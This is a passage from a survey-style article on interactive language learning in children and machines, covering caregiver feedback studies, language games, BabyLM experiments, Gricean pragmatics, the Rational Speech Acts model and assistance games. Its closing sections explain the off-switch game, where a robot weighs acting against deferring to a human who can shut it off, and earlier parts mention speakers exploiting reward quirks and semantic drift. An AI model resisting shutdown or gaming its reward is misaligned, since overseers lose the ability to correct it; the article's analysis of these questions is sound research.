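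The other reply is that Brown and Hanlon's finding concerns only explicit corrections. *Communicative Feedback in Response to Children's Grammatical Errors* (Nikolaus, Prévot and Fourtassi, 2023) examined a large collection of transcribed conversations. Caregivers were more likely to acknowledge a sentence when it was grammatical and to ask for clarification when it was not. After these requests, children's next attempts were more grammatical.

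Even if the difference is real, a child can learn little from a single request. Suppose, for illustration, that a parent says "Hm?" after 10% of ungrammatical sentences and 5% of grammatical ones. If a sentence was equally likely to be grammatical or ungrammatical, hearing "Hm?" raises the probability that it was ungrammatical from 50% to 67%. Not hearing it lowers the probability only to about 49%. A child would have to combine many such responses and work out what the sentences that prompted "Hm?" had in common.

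Researchers can't ethically deprive children of one kind of feedback for years, so they have turned to small language models. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, pretrained models on up to 10 million words of speech to children, then rewarded them for producing the kinds of sentences that had drawn particular reactions from real caregivers. The most useful reaction was reusing the child's sentence pattern, as when "I eat" gets the reply "Mommy eats too". Rewarding sentences likely to get this response increased the share of grammatical sentences by roughly 6 to 8 percentage points. Rewarding sentences unlikely to prompt a clarification request increased it by about 3 to 5 points. Rewarding sentences that kept the caregiver on topic made the grammar worse, possibly because caregivers also stay on topic when they rephrase a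 child's mistake.

None of these rewards reliably improved the models' ability to tell grammatical sentences from nearly identical ungrammatical ones. A reward that directly targeted grammatical errors did, so the models were capable of learning more. The other rewards may therefore have taught them to favour constructions they already knew. The standard tests may also have missed some progress, because they don't concentrate on errors where something obligatory is left out, like the "I" in "Need some milk". Fourtassi notes that these make up at least 40% of children's errors.

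### Learning without taking part

Adults in many cultures talk to infants in a higher pitch and shorter sentences. But the anthropologists Bambi Schieffelin and Elinor Ochs described communities where adults don't do this, and children there learn to talk too. Children elsewhere also overhear a lot of speech. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* cites a study in which 11-month-olds heard about 300 utterances an hour from parents speaking to them, and another 500 meant for someone else.

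This is good evidence against the idea that infants need lessons or constant conversation. It is weaker evidence against a role for communicative feedback, because a toddler in any community who asks for water will see whether someone brings it. Overhearing also differs from watching television, because the people nearby are often talking about things the child can see and handle. According to *Social Interaction Affects Neural Outcomes of Sign Language Learning*, deaf parents who tried to teach their hearing children spoken English through television did not succeed.

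The clearest case of learning without taking part comes from two neural networks that never spoke and that nobody responded to. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, used recordings from a camera that one child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They extracted 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances from 61 hours of video, about 1% of the child's waking hours. They trained one network to turn frames into lists of numbers and the other to do the same for utterances. Training made the lists for a frame and an utterance more similar if the two had occurred together and less similar if they had not.

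The researchers then gave the model a word and four frames from the child's recordings. It chose the right frame 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When the researchers shuffled the utterances so that they no longer matched the frames, accuracy fell to 26.7%, so the model had learned from which words and images occurred together. Accuracy was only 34.7% with pictures of single objects on a white background, which looked quite different from the child's home. Vong and colleagues also estimated that one directly labelled picture was worth at least seven examples from natural speech.

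The main result doesn't seem to depend on this particular child. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, repeated the work with about 500 hours of video from three children, and the models learned links between words and objects from each child's recordings. Bowers (2025) raised another objection, that such models reveal nothing about children because they train so differently. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) answers part of this by training a model in a single pass through the recordings, in their original order, since a child can't relive the same months repeatedly. The model still learned which words went with which objects.

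But other people had already made these recordings easier to learn from. The camera pointed wherever the child's head did, and the transcripts include people talking to the child about what the child was doing, as in "You want to pour that in the bucket?" *Objects Before Words* (2026) notes that the object being named is often missing from the frame. Even so, the model benefited from a caregiver's interaction with the child, though it only learned passively from the recordings.

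### What depends on a responsive partner

A learner can therefore link common nouns to visible objects without anyone responding to it, if people often talk about objects that are in view. Infants can also learn some sound patterns without a partner. Kuhl and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which infants learned from recordings of a few artificial syllables, but suggest that a live person matters more with natural speech, when infants hear tens of thousands of syllables from several speakers. The babbling study is stronger evidence that well-timed responses change the sounds infants make.

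It is less clear how much other people help children learn grammar. Correction is not essential, since language models learn grammar without it, but people's reactions may still help children learn it sooner or make fewer mistakes. In *Wanting to be Understood*, Xu, Ralston and colleagues found that feedback from a simulated parent made a small model easier to understand but did not consistently improve its grammar or its knowledge of word meanings. This fits the idea that partners help a learner most with getting a message across.

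A partner's reactions are also especially useful for showing children that they have misunderstood something. Beuls and Van Eecke describe a Flemish toddler who had heard adults say "goed weekend" ("have a good weekend") when leaving the day-care centre. At home, the toddler began saying it before leaving the room for a few minutes to fetch a toy. The child had worked out that it was a way of saying goodbye, but not that it is only said before a weekend. Hearing it on enough Fridays might teach the child this without help, but a puzzled look on a Tuesday could reveal the mistake at once.

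## Machines that learn words by playing communication games

Since the 1990s, some researchers have built robots and simulated agents that start with no words and learn them by playing games with a partner. Each game has a goal, such as picking out an object, so the learner finds out whether communication worked. More recently, other researchers have tried the same idea on language models.

### A robot dog and a red ball

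In *Social Language Learning*, Steels uses Wittgenstein's term "language game" for a routine exchange between two partners about a situation they share. One partner, the mediator, already knows the language and has a practical goal. If the mediator says "Give me that pen" and the learner picks up a sheet of paper, the mediator may reply "No, not the paper, the pen" and point. The mediator never explains what "pen" means, and neither partner can see what the other is thinking. The learner finds out only that it chose the wrong object and which one was right.

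Steels and Frédéric Kaplan played such games with AIBO, Sony's robot dog, and three toys: a red ball, a yellow toy called Smiley and a toy dog called Poo-Chi. A person said "look", showed the robot a toy and named it. The robot repeated the word as a question, and if the person confirmed it, the robot stored the word with the camera image. To name a toy later, the robot found the stored image most like the current one and chose the word with the highest score for that image. A correct answer raised the word's score and lowered the scores of competing words. A wrong answer lowered the word's score, and if the person supplied the right word, the robot stored that too.

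In four sessions, each starting from nothing, the robot gave the right name 80% to 85% of the time on average, including its first attempts. Kaplan then had a standard program group the images from 164 of these exchanges by similarity, without the words. It found eight groups, which mostly reflected lighting and background. Even after Kaplan gave each group the name that suited it best, only 47% of the images had the right name.

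Steels concluded that a learner can't find the concepts it needs for communication without the influence of language. The comparison does show that the toys didn't form obvious categories that only needed labels. But only the robot heard the names, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of interaction from the benefit of hearing names. A fairer comparison would have given a program the same images and words but no chance to respond. The model that learned from one child's head camera learned this way, and it did link words to objects.

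### Ten agents invent a vocabulary

A person taught AIBO words that already existed. Beuls and Van Eecke describe an experiment, which Botoko Ekila and colleagues first published in 2024, where no one knows any words at the start. Ten simulated agents perceive each object as a list of measurements, such as its area, its colour values and its number of corners. One round of their game goes like this:

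1. The program draws a scene of three to ten objects.
2. It picks two agents at random and makes one the speaker and the other the listener.
3. It picks one object as the topic and reveals it only to the speaker.
4. The speaker says a word that fits the topic better than it fits anything else in the scene. If the speaker has no such word, it makes one up, such as "demoxu".
5. The listener points to the object that fits the word best, or signals that it doesn't know the word.
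6. The speaker signals success or failure, and after a failure it points to the topic.
7. Both agents update their vocabularies.

For each word, an agent stores three numbers per measurement: a typical value µ, a spread σ, and a weight ω for how much the measurement matters to the word. The similarity between the word's concept *c* and an object *X* with measurements x₁, x₂ and so on is

sim(c, X) = Σᵢ (ωᵢ / Σⱼ ωⱼ) · exp(−|xᵢ − µᵢ| / σᵢ)

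The exponential is 1 when a measurement equals its typical value and falls towards 0 as the measurement moves away from that value. The formula takes a weighted average of these exponentials.

In one version of the game, the objects were wine samples. Suppose the word "walibu" depends only on sugar, with a typical value of 12 grams per litre and a spread of 1. If the topic has 13 grams, its similarity to "walibu" is exp(−1), or about 0.37. If the closest other wine in the scene has 15 grams, its similarity is exp(−3), or about 0.05. The speaker multiplies the difference, 0.32, by the word's score, which records how well the word has worked before. A new word has a score of 0.5, so if "walibu" is new, its result is 0.16. The speaker says the word with the highest result.

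If the listener points to the right wine, both agents raise the score of "walibu" by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.6. In the same scene the word would now get 0.19, which makes the speaker more likely to choose it. Both agents also move the word's typical value towards the wine they have just discussed, and give more weight to the measurements that set this wine apart. Other words that would have singled out the same wine lose up to 0.02, and those closer in meaning to "walibu" lose more. If the listener points to the wrong wine, both agents lower the word's score by 0.1. If the listener has never heard the word, it learns the word with the topic's measurements as its initial meaning.

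Success therefore makes a word more common, which gives it more chances to succeed. A new word reaches the maximum score of 1 once it has had five more successes than failures. It takes at least 25 defeats for a rival that nobody uses to fall from 0.5 to 0, so agents can still understand a word long after they stop saying it.

The researchers ran a million rounds in each of three domains: pictures of geometric objects, chemical analyses of wine, and credit card transactions. With the geometric objects, listeners chose correctly about 90% of the time after 50,000 rounds, when each agent had taken part in about 10,000. At that point an agent used about 90 words. By the end it used just over 50, because the less successful words had fallen out of use.

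The researchers then stopped all learning and tested the agents on scenes they hadn't seen before. Listeners chose correctly in more than 99.5% of rounds in all three domains, while guessing would have been right at most a third of the time. The listener would have used the same word as the speaker in 94% of rounds with geometric objects, 89% with wines and 88% with transactions. Listeners can succeed more often than they agree with the speaker's choice of word because an agent can understand a word it wouldn't have chosen.

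The words that emerged marked distinctions that helped the agents tell the objects apart, whether or not people make the same ones. One agent used "demoxu" mostly for small spheres, and "zapose" came to mean a wine with about 12.3 grams of sugar per litre, which people would call medium dry. For the transactions, "ziseni" meant a low value on a statistical measure that has no everyday name.

The agents had more information than a reward for success or failure would give them. In a scene with ten objects, learning that the listener chose wrongly rules out only one object, whereas pointing identifies the right one. The experiment shows how far agents can get with a partner who always reveals the answer.

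### Guessing the question from the answer

In a second experiment that Beuls and Van Eecke describe, a learner had to acquire some English, including its sentence patterns. A tutor asked the learner questions about pictures of geometric objects. When the learner failed to answer correctly, the tutor gave the right answer but didn't explain the question.

The learner began without any words, but it could already distinguish colours, sizes and materials. It could also perform basic operations, such as dividing a picture into objects, selecting those of a certain kind, combining sets and counting. It treated the meaning of a question as a small program made of these operations. Suppose the tutor asks "How many blocks are there?" and gives the answer, 4. The learner searches for a program that produces 4 for this picture, and may find "divide the picture into objects, select the cubes, count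 them". It stores this program as the meaning of the whole question.

Later the tutor asks "How many spheres are there?" and the answer is 3. The learner finds a program that selects the spheres and counts them. It then compares the two questions and their programs, and derives a general pattern, "How many Xs are there?", along with the words "block" and "sphere". The same combination of intention reading and pattern finding could teach a child "bear gone" and "ball gone".

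Several programs usually give the same answer. If the first picture had also contained four red objects, counting them would have given 4 as well, and the learner might have concluded that "blocks" means red things. That guess would fail as soon as a picture contained different numbers of cubes and red objects. Each stored pattern has a score that rises when the pattern succeeds and falls when it fails, much as the score of "walibu" did, so patterns that work in many pictures replace those that worked once by coincidence. The learner could answer nothing at first, but after about 25,000 questions it answered almost every question correctly. It could also use the same patterns to ask questions.

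The learner gets much more information from an answer such as 4 than from "right" or "wrong", because few programs produce that number. Even so, it could find the right program only because its designers had supplied all the operations it needed. It learned which English words went with those operations.

### Language models rewarded for being understood

These agents used single words or short questions about visible objects. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) designed a game for language models in which the speaker has to convey information from a text. The speaker, a small model called T5, reads a passage and summarizes it. The listener, a model that can already answer questions, receives the summary and a question about the passage, but not the passage itself. The speaker doesn't see the question, so its summary has to include anything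 that might matter. A program scores how much the wording of the listener's answer overlaps with the correct answer, from 0 to 1. This score is the reward used to train the speaker, while the listener stays unchanged.

Copying out the whole passage would be an easy way to earn this reward, so Stöpler and colleagues subtracted a penalty for length:

score = (1 − λ) · overlap(answer, correct answer) − λ · (length of summary / length of passage)

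The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much brevity counts. Suppose λ is 0.5, and a summary half as long as the passage leads to an overlap of 0.8. Its score is 0.4 − 0.25, or 0.15. If the speaker drops words like "the" and "of", the summary might shrink to 35% of the passage's length and the overlap might fall to 0.7. The score would rise to 0.35 − 0.175, or 0.175, so the speaker would score higher by writing ungrammatically.

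Before training the speaker, Stöpler and colleagues tested whether the listener needed grammatical text. Its answers got steadily worse as they scrambled or deleted more words in the passages, so the reward contained some information about grammar. But removing all the most common function words had little effect on its answers.

Without a penalty, the summaries grew during training from about half the length of the passage to more than 70%. With a strong length penalty, the speaker left out function words and packed in content. It reduced a paragraph about photographs of the Apollo landing sites to "(31 mi) above the Moon." The researchers also tried a penalty that was larger when the listener assigned the summary a lower probability. Odd sequences of words are improbable, so leaving out "the" helped less, and the summaries stayed closer to normal English.

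None of this improved the speaker's grammar, measured either by the errors in its summaries or by its ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The researchers also tried the game on a speaker trained from scratch, with only a little training in predicting text. In four runs its reward never rose, and its output soon turned into nonsense.

This is weak evidence that communicative success can't teach grammar, because training lasted only 240 steps, on about half a million tokens, and T5 was close to chance on the grammar test beforehand. The telegraphic summaries are more informative. The listener could understand them without "the", which suggests that a reward for being understood teaches a speaker what its particular listener needs.

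### Semantic drift

Stöpler and colleagues kept the listener fixed partly to prevent semantic drift, in which the words of a speaker and a listener that train together gradually lose their ordinary meanings. Suppose the builder and the assistant are both models that know English, and both earn a reward whenever the assistant brings the right stone. If the builder says "beam" when it needs a slab, and the assistant happens to bring a slab, training makes both of them more likely to do this again. Eventually the two words may swap meanings. The models still succeed as often as before, so the reward doesn't push them back to English, but a person who asks for a beam gets a slab.

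The ten agents had no earlier language to drift away from, and any made-up word worked as well as another. Drift is a serious failure in a machine that people are supposed to talk to, and the game score doesn't reveal it. Two machines' success in communicating with each other is therefore poor evidence that either will understand a person.

A fixed listener helps keep the language from drifting because it keeps bringing a beam when the speaker says "beam". But Stöpler and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Lazaridou and colleagues, which found that a speaker can still drift by exploiting quirks in how the listener responds. If a meaningless string of letters happened to make the listener bring a slab, the speaker could learn to say that instead. A human partner also keeps the language from drifting. AIBO learned to call the ball "ball" because the person who played with it never called the ball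 anything else.

### Trials, demonstrations and rewards

A fluent speaker can help a learner by judging what it says or by showing it what to say. Nikolaus and Fourtassi (2021) built a model that combined passive learning with rewards for the sentences it produced. The reward depended on how much a sentence's wording overlapped with a reference text, which stood in for communicative success. According to *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (Ma, Wang and Chai, 2024), combining passive and reward-based learning from the start made this model worse.

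Ma and colleagues got a better result when they added demonstrations. Their student was an untrained copy of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and their teacher was another copy that had trained for 100,000 steps. Both continued a sentence from its first five tokens. The student's continuation was its trial, and the teacher's was the demonstration.

To reward the student's trials and the teacher's demonstrations, Ma and colleagues trained another model to estimate which training step a piece of text was typical of. If the estimate was step n̂ and the student had reached step *n*, the reward was log(n̂/n). Text typical of step 5,000 earned a positive reward at step 500 and a negative one at step 50,000. After every three steps of ordinary text prediction, the student took one step of learning from the rewards for its own trial and the teacher's demonstration.

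Ma and colleagues counted the student as having learned common words once its uncertainty about them had fallen halfway from its highest to its lowest level. On a collection of text resembling what children hear and read, a student trained only to predict text took about 870 steps. Adding trials reduced this to about 790, adding demonstrations to about 400, and adding both to about 130. The difference then shrank, and by the end of training all the students had learned about the same number of words.

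Most of the benefit therefore depended on the teacher's examples, though the student's trials added a lot when combined with them. This is probably because, when the student's own attempt earns a low reward, the teacher's continuation of the same words gives it something better to move towards. When the researchers stopped the teacher from using 40 particular words, the student learned those words more slowly. The student's own practice seemed to matter more for verbs and function words than for nouns.

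Ma and colleagues call this corrective feedback, but their teacher only continued the same five tokens, without seeing what the student had written. Their test measured how well the student predicted words in text, which doesn't show that it could use them to communicate.

### The BabyLM challenge

The BabyLM challenge is a competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear by the age of 12. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first year with a track for interaction. In this track, entrants could use a larger model as a teacher for their own model, the student. The teacher could grade the student's text, rewrite it or respond in any other way, as long as the student didn't see the teacher's internal probabilities. Anything the teacher wrote for the student counted towards the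 100 million words.

The winner averaged 37.6 across language tests and measures of how closely a model resembles people. The organizers' entry, which learned from a teacher's corrections, scored 37.3. The best model in the text-only track scored 43.5, and Charpentier and colleagues concluded that interaction was not yet as effective as pretraining on text. But that model also had a different design from the two interactive models, which were both versions of GPT-2. A GPT-2 trained only on text scored 36.2, slightly below the interactive models' scores, by 1.1 to 1.4 points.

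The two models learned from their teachers in different ways. In the organizers' entry, the student completed a passage and the teacher rewrote the completion. The student then learned to predict the rewritten text and to prefer it to its own. *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) describes the winner, which received no text from its teacher. It continued a fairy-tale opening, and the teacher graded the story's readability, coherence and creativity from 0 to 3 each. The reward was based on the total, with a bonus for length.

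Training with this reward raised the teacher's grades for the stories. A student that practised storytelling after pretraining on 90 million words got higher grades than one pretrained on 500 million words without practice. Mayer Martins and colleagues concluded that one million words of interaction, counting only the words given to the student, improved storytelling as much as 410 million words of pretraining. The comparison favours practice, though, because the same teacher set the rewards and the final grades, and every story began with the same opening. Practice also required the student to write about 20 million words and took 20 hours on a graphics processor, compared with less than 10 hours for pretraining on 900 million words.

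Outside storytelling, the clearest change was in tracking what each box contains after a series of moves, where accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.1%. Knowledge of grammar hardly changed. Students that had read only 20 million words beforehand learned to write longer stories, but the teacher still gave them almost no reward. The reward began to help somewhere between 20 and 50 million words of prior reading. This fits the failure of Stöpler and colleagues' untrained speaker, since a reward can only select among things a model already sometimes does.

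Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, compared learning from examples with learning from rewards in a single model. They pretrained it on 10 million words of conversation between children and caregivers, then tested whether it could tell a child's real reply from a random one. It was right 64.3% of the time. Training it to prefer real replies to random ones raised this to 68.4%, while training it with replies written by a teacher model raised it only to 64.9%. All four kinds of reward they tried, such as a teacher's grade or similarity to a teacher's reply, lowered accuracy, to between 60.6% and 63.7%.

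The successful training used the same kind of pairs as the test, so part of that gain may come from practice at the test. Three of the four rewards improved the model's ability to keep track of what was in the boxes. The teacher's grade helped most, raising accuracy from 30.7% to 36.0%. The fourth reward, for using the same words as the teacher, lowered accuracy to 16.2%. Neither examples nor rewards clearly improved the model's grammar.

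Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied longer conversations in *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*. A teacher rewrote the student model's turns, and the student learned to prefer the rewritten versions. Its replies became more grammatical and cohesive. Adapting the teacher's language to the student's level, as caregivers do with children, brought little further improvement.

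In these experiments, the faster word learning and the improved conversation came mainly from examples, while the improved storytelling came from reward alone. A teacher's examples supply words and sentences that the student might not have produced for a long time. They also make it harder to attribute the gain to interaction, because the student could have read the same sentences without interacting with anyone. The storytelling reward did depend on what the student wrote, but it came from a judge that did not need the story for anything.

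### Small worlds, simulated partners and built-in operations

All these worlds are tiny. AIBO learned three names, and the ten agents needed about 50 words for scenes of at most ten objects. The ten agents do generalize to new scenes, but only within a domain where every object has the same few measurements and the speaker's only goal is to single one out. Beuls and Van Eecke argue that such agents don't make things up like language models do, because what they say is tied to what they perceive. This is true, but the agents also can't say anything about what isn't in front of them. The summarising game avoids this restriction by using text, but loses the connection to perception.

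The method may not extend to ordinary conversation. In a reference game, a program can check whether the listener chose the right object. There's no such check when someone asks for advice or tells a joke, and agents could game any substitute measure. Beuls and Van Eecke don't expect such agents to match large language models in the near future. They offer the experiments as evidence that another way of learning is possible, and the experiments support that.

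Most of the partners were also simulated. The ten agents all ran the same program and, in the version described here, had the same sensors. Beuls and Van Eecke report that the original method also worked when agents' sensors differed or suddenly broke. The agents' partners always cooperated and pointed to the right object, whereas a person might be distracted, point vaguely or give up. Beuls and Van Eecke think that using real people for every step would be impossible with models that need so much data, and suggest realistic simulations as a compromise.

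Claims about efficiency have a further problem when the partner is a language model. The student may have seen only 100 million words, but Llama 3.1, which taught several of the BabyLM students, was trained on trillions, and its grades and corrections pass on some of what it learned. The experiments are therefore less informative about how a child manages with so little language, since a child's caregivers haven't read trillions of words. The problem matters less to an engineer who wants a capable small model and already has a large one.

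The objection about built-in abilities applies most strongly to the learner that answered questions. Its designers gave it the ability to count and select, and the tutor asked questions that those operations could answer. If the tutor had asked which object looked out of place, the learner could never have found the right program. Children don't start from nothing either, and a learner without any abilities couldn't guess at a meaning. But someone would have to supply the right operations for each new domain, much as programmers once had to write rules by hand for SHRDLU's blocks. The ten agents needed less help because they formed their own concepts, though people still chose to measure corners and areas for them.

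## Working out what a person means

In most of the communication games, the speaker points to the right object when the listener gets it wrong. People in ordinary conversation seldom correct each other so directly, and they often mean something their words don't say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* notes that someone who hears "Could you close the door?" usually closes the door instead of answering "Yes". Grice, a philosopher, proposed that listeners work out such meanings by asking why a cooperative speaker would have chosen those words. Later researchers expressed this reasoning as equations, and similar equations let a machine infer a person's goals from their actions.

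### Grice's cooperative speaker

In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) imagined a driver beside a stranded car who says "I am out of petrol." A passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be pointless if the garage were shut, so the driver can infer that the passer-by thinks it may well be open and have petrol to sell. Grice called this kind of meaning, which a speaker conveys without saying it, an implicature.

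The inference depends on what Grice called the Cooperative Principle, that people contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires. It implies more specific maxims, which are that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more, say only what they believe and have evidence for, stay relevant, and be clear. When a remark seems to break one of these maxims, the listener looks for a belief the speaker might hold that would make the remark cooperative. If the speaker knows the listener can work out this belief and does nothing to prevent that, the listener can take the belief as part of what the speaker meant.

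What a person leaves out can be informative for the same reason. Grice's example is a teacher who recommends a pupil for a job in philosophy by writing only that the pupil's English is excellent and that he attended tutorials regularly. Because the teacher knows the pupil's work and knows that the reader wants to hear about it, the reader will conclude that the pupil is no good at philosophy.

These principles don't always lead to one answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* lists several difficulties, including that the principles predict implicatures that don't exist and that speakers often have goals besides being informative. Grice accepted that when a remark has several possible explanations, what the speaker implied is indeterminate. The maxims also don't specify how confident a listener should be in an interpretation.

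### The Rational Speech Acts model

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, put numbers on this reasoning. Their approach became known as the Rational Speech Acts model. It describes a listener who reasons about a speaker, who in turn reasons about a simpler listener who takes every word literally. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (2016), give one equation for each of the three:

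Literal listener: P_Lit(w | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(w) · P(w)

Speaker: P_S(u | w) ∝ exp(α · log P_Lit(w | u))

Pragmatic listener: P_L(w | u) ∝ P_S(u | w) · P(w)

Here *u* is an utterance and *w* is a situation the speaker might be describing. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so one calculates the right-hand side for every possibility, then scales the results to add up to 1. ⟦u⟧(w) is 1 if the utterance is literally true in that situation and 0 if it is false. The prior, P(w), is how likely the situation was before anyone spoke. The number α sets how strongly the speaker prefers informative utterances.

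In a simple example, there are two faces, one with just glasses and one with glasses and a hat. The speaker's friend is one of them, and the speaker can say only "glasses" or "hat". Both faces are equally likely beforehand, and α is 1.

The literal listener who hears "glasses" gives each face a probability of 50%, because the word is true of both. A literal listener who hears "hat" gives the face with the hat 100%. The speaker chooses words in proportion to how likely they are to make the literal listener pick the right face. If the friend has a hat, "hat" gets 1 and "glasses" gets 0.5, so the speaker says "hat" two-thirds of the time and "glasses" one-third. If the friend has no hat, "hat" would be false, so the speaker always says "glasses". A pragmatic listener who hears "glasses" weights each face by how often the speaker would say "glasses" for it, which is 1 without a hat and 1/3 with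 one. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights give the face without a hat 75% and the face with one 25%.

Context can enter through the prior. If the pragmatic listener knows that the friend is three times as likely to be the one with the hat, the comparison becomes 1 × 0.25 against 1/3 × 0.75. These are equal, so the listener is back to 50/50. (This keeps the literal listener's prior even, which is the usual assumption in Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*.)

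The pragmatic listener does better than the literal one from the same words. This is consistent with Cheng and Cotterell's ceiling on what an utterance can convey, because that ceiling depends on how speakers choose their words. The literal listener ignores some of the information in that choice.

Scontras and colleagues show that the speaker equation covers three of Grice's four groups of maxims. A false utterance gets a probability of zero, and the speaker prefers whichever of two true utterances rules out more. Subtracting a penalty for utterances that are long or hard to produce makes the speaker prefer brevity. Goodman and Frank describe how to add relevance by counting only information about the current topic.

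Frank and Goodman tested the model with sets of three objects, such as a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. They asked one group of people to bet on which word a speaker would use for a particular object. A second group bet on which object a speaker meant by a word the group didn't know. Their bets measured the prior. A third group made the same bet but knew the word.

The average bets matched the model's predictions closely, with correlations of 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners, where 1 would be perfect. The objects' prior probabilities alone did not predict the listeners' bets. Some cases were easy because only one object fitted the word, and when predictions of 0 and 100 were excluded, the correlation for listeners fell to 0.87. That is still impressive, but the task was unusually simple because everyone could see the few other words the speaker could have used.

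Much of the difficulty for children seems to be knowing these alternatives. Goodman and Frank cite a study in which most five-year-olds agreed that "some of the horses jumped over the fence" when all of them had, though an adult would expect the speaker to have said "all". Yet three-year-olds show signs of succeeding at games like the one with the faces, where the alternatives are in plain view. The five-year-olds may be able to reason about speakers but not yet think of "all" when they hear "some". *Learning and using language via recursive pragmatic reasoning about other agents* (Smith, Goodman and Frank, 2013) also applies the model to word learning, with a learner who infers the literal meanings of words from how speakers use them.

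### Speakers who don't fit the equations

Real speakers don't always behave like the one in the model. Goodman and Frank note that helpful speakers will often say "glasses and no hat", which is redundant if the listener reasons well but sensible if the listener might not. People also speak under time pressure, make mistakes and forget what the listener can't see. The model describes what listeners assume about speakers, and Goodman and Frank admit that this assumption may be optimistic.

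Irony causes a more basic problem. In an example from the *Implicature* entry, a truck driver in a blizzard says "The weather's lovely." The literal listener takes the sentence as true and gives no probability to bad weather. The speaker in the model would therefore never say it in a blizzard, and the pragmatic listener concludes that the weather can't be bad. *(RSA)^2* (2025) proves that the standard model always gives zero probability to interpretations that conflict with an utterance's literal meaning. The paper proposes a listener who also considers which rhetorical strategy the speaker might be using.

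Speakers don't always claim that what they say is true. Someone reading a sign aloud, for example, only has to say what is printed on it. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) changes the speaker equation so that different speech acts, such as reading aloud and asserting, can follow different norms. Both changes help by giving the listener more interpretations to consider, but a designer has to think of those interpretations in advance.

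### From words to goals

Grice saw talking as one kind of purposeful action. If a mechanic needs four screws, a cooperative helper hands over four, not two or six. An observer can therefore apply the same reasoning to actions, by asking which goal would have led a person to do one thing rather than another. The survey *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (2022) lists several such models of non-linguistic communication as variations on Rational Speech Acts.

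A machine can use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a person's reward from their behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and finds good actions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with using this method to build a helpful robot. The first is that the robot could adopt the person's reward as its own. If it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should bring them coffee rather than try to get coffee for itself. The second is that the method assumes people behave as if nobody were learning from them. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible doesn't show the robot where the spare coffee is or what an unfamiliar button does.

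Their solution was to treat helping as a two-player game, now often called an assistance game. The person knows a value θ that describes what they want, while the robot knows only how likely each possible θ is. At each step, both players observe the state of the world, *s*, and act. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the person's action and a_R is the robot's. Both try to maximize the total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. Since the robot's reward depends on something only the person knows, the robot has a reason to learn from the person, and the person has a reason to teach it.

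In their example, a person wants some mixture of paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items of their choice. The robot watches, and then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

If θ is 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, they give up 0.02 but show the robot that the preference is weak. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best solution, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, and the robot infers from that choice that θ is in this range.

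Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid in which some places were worth more than others. An efficient demonstration went straight to the best place and stayed there. A demonstration chosen to be informative also visited the other good places, and robots that learned from it later earned more of the available reward, a result that held across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. The experiment shows that informative demonstrations can help robots learn, but it doesn't show that people will teach well, because no real people took part.

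Assistance games are hard to solve because each player must account for how the robot's beliefs will change. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that needs exponentially less computation and doesn't require the person to be perfectly rational. In the larger games this method could solve, the person still taught and the robot still interpreted the person's actions as teaching.

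### When waiting beats acting

A robot that is unsure what someone wants may also do better to check first. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off. The model assigns a value of 0 to the robot being off.

For example, a robot on the building site is about to cut a slab in half. There is a 60% chance that the builder wants the cut, which would then be worth 10, and a 40% chance that the cut would ruin the slab and be worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits for the builder to decide, and the builder always decides correctly, the cut goes ahead only when it is wanted, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

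The game's scoring doesn't include the builder's time, but we can account for it by subtracting something for each interruption. Asking gains 4 here, so it would still be worthwhile if we subtracted 3. If the robot were 99% sure, acting would be worth 9.8 and asking 9.9, so subtracting 0.5 would make asking worse than acting. A machine that asks about everything is therefore also less helpful than it could be.

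Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when the person decides rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The robot then has a reason to leave its off switch alone, even without a special rule, because it can infer from being switched off that the action would have been a mistake.

The argument is weaker when people make mistakes. If the builder decides correctly with probability *q*, waiting is worth

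0.6 × q × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − q) × 10 = 10q − 4

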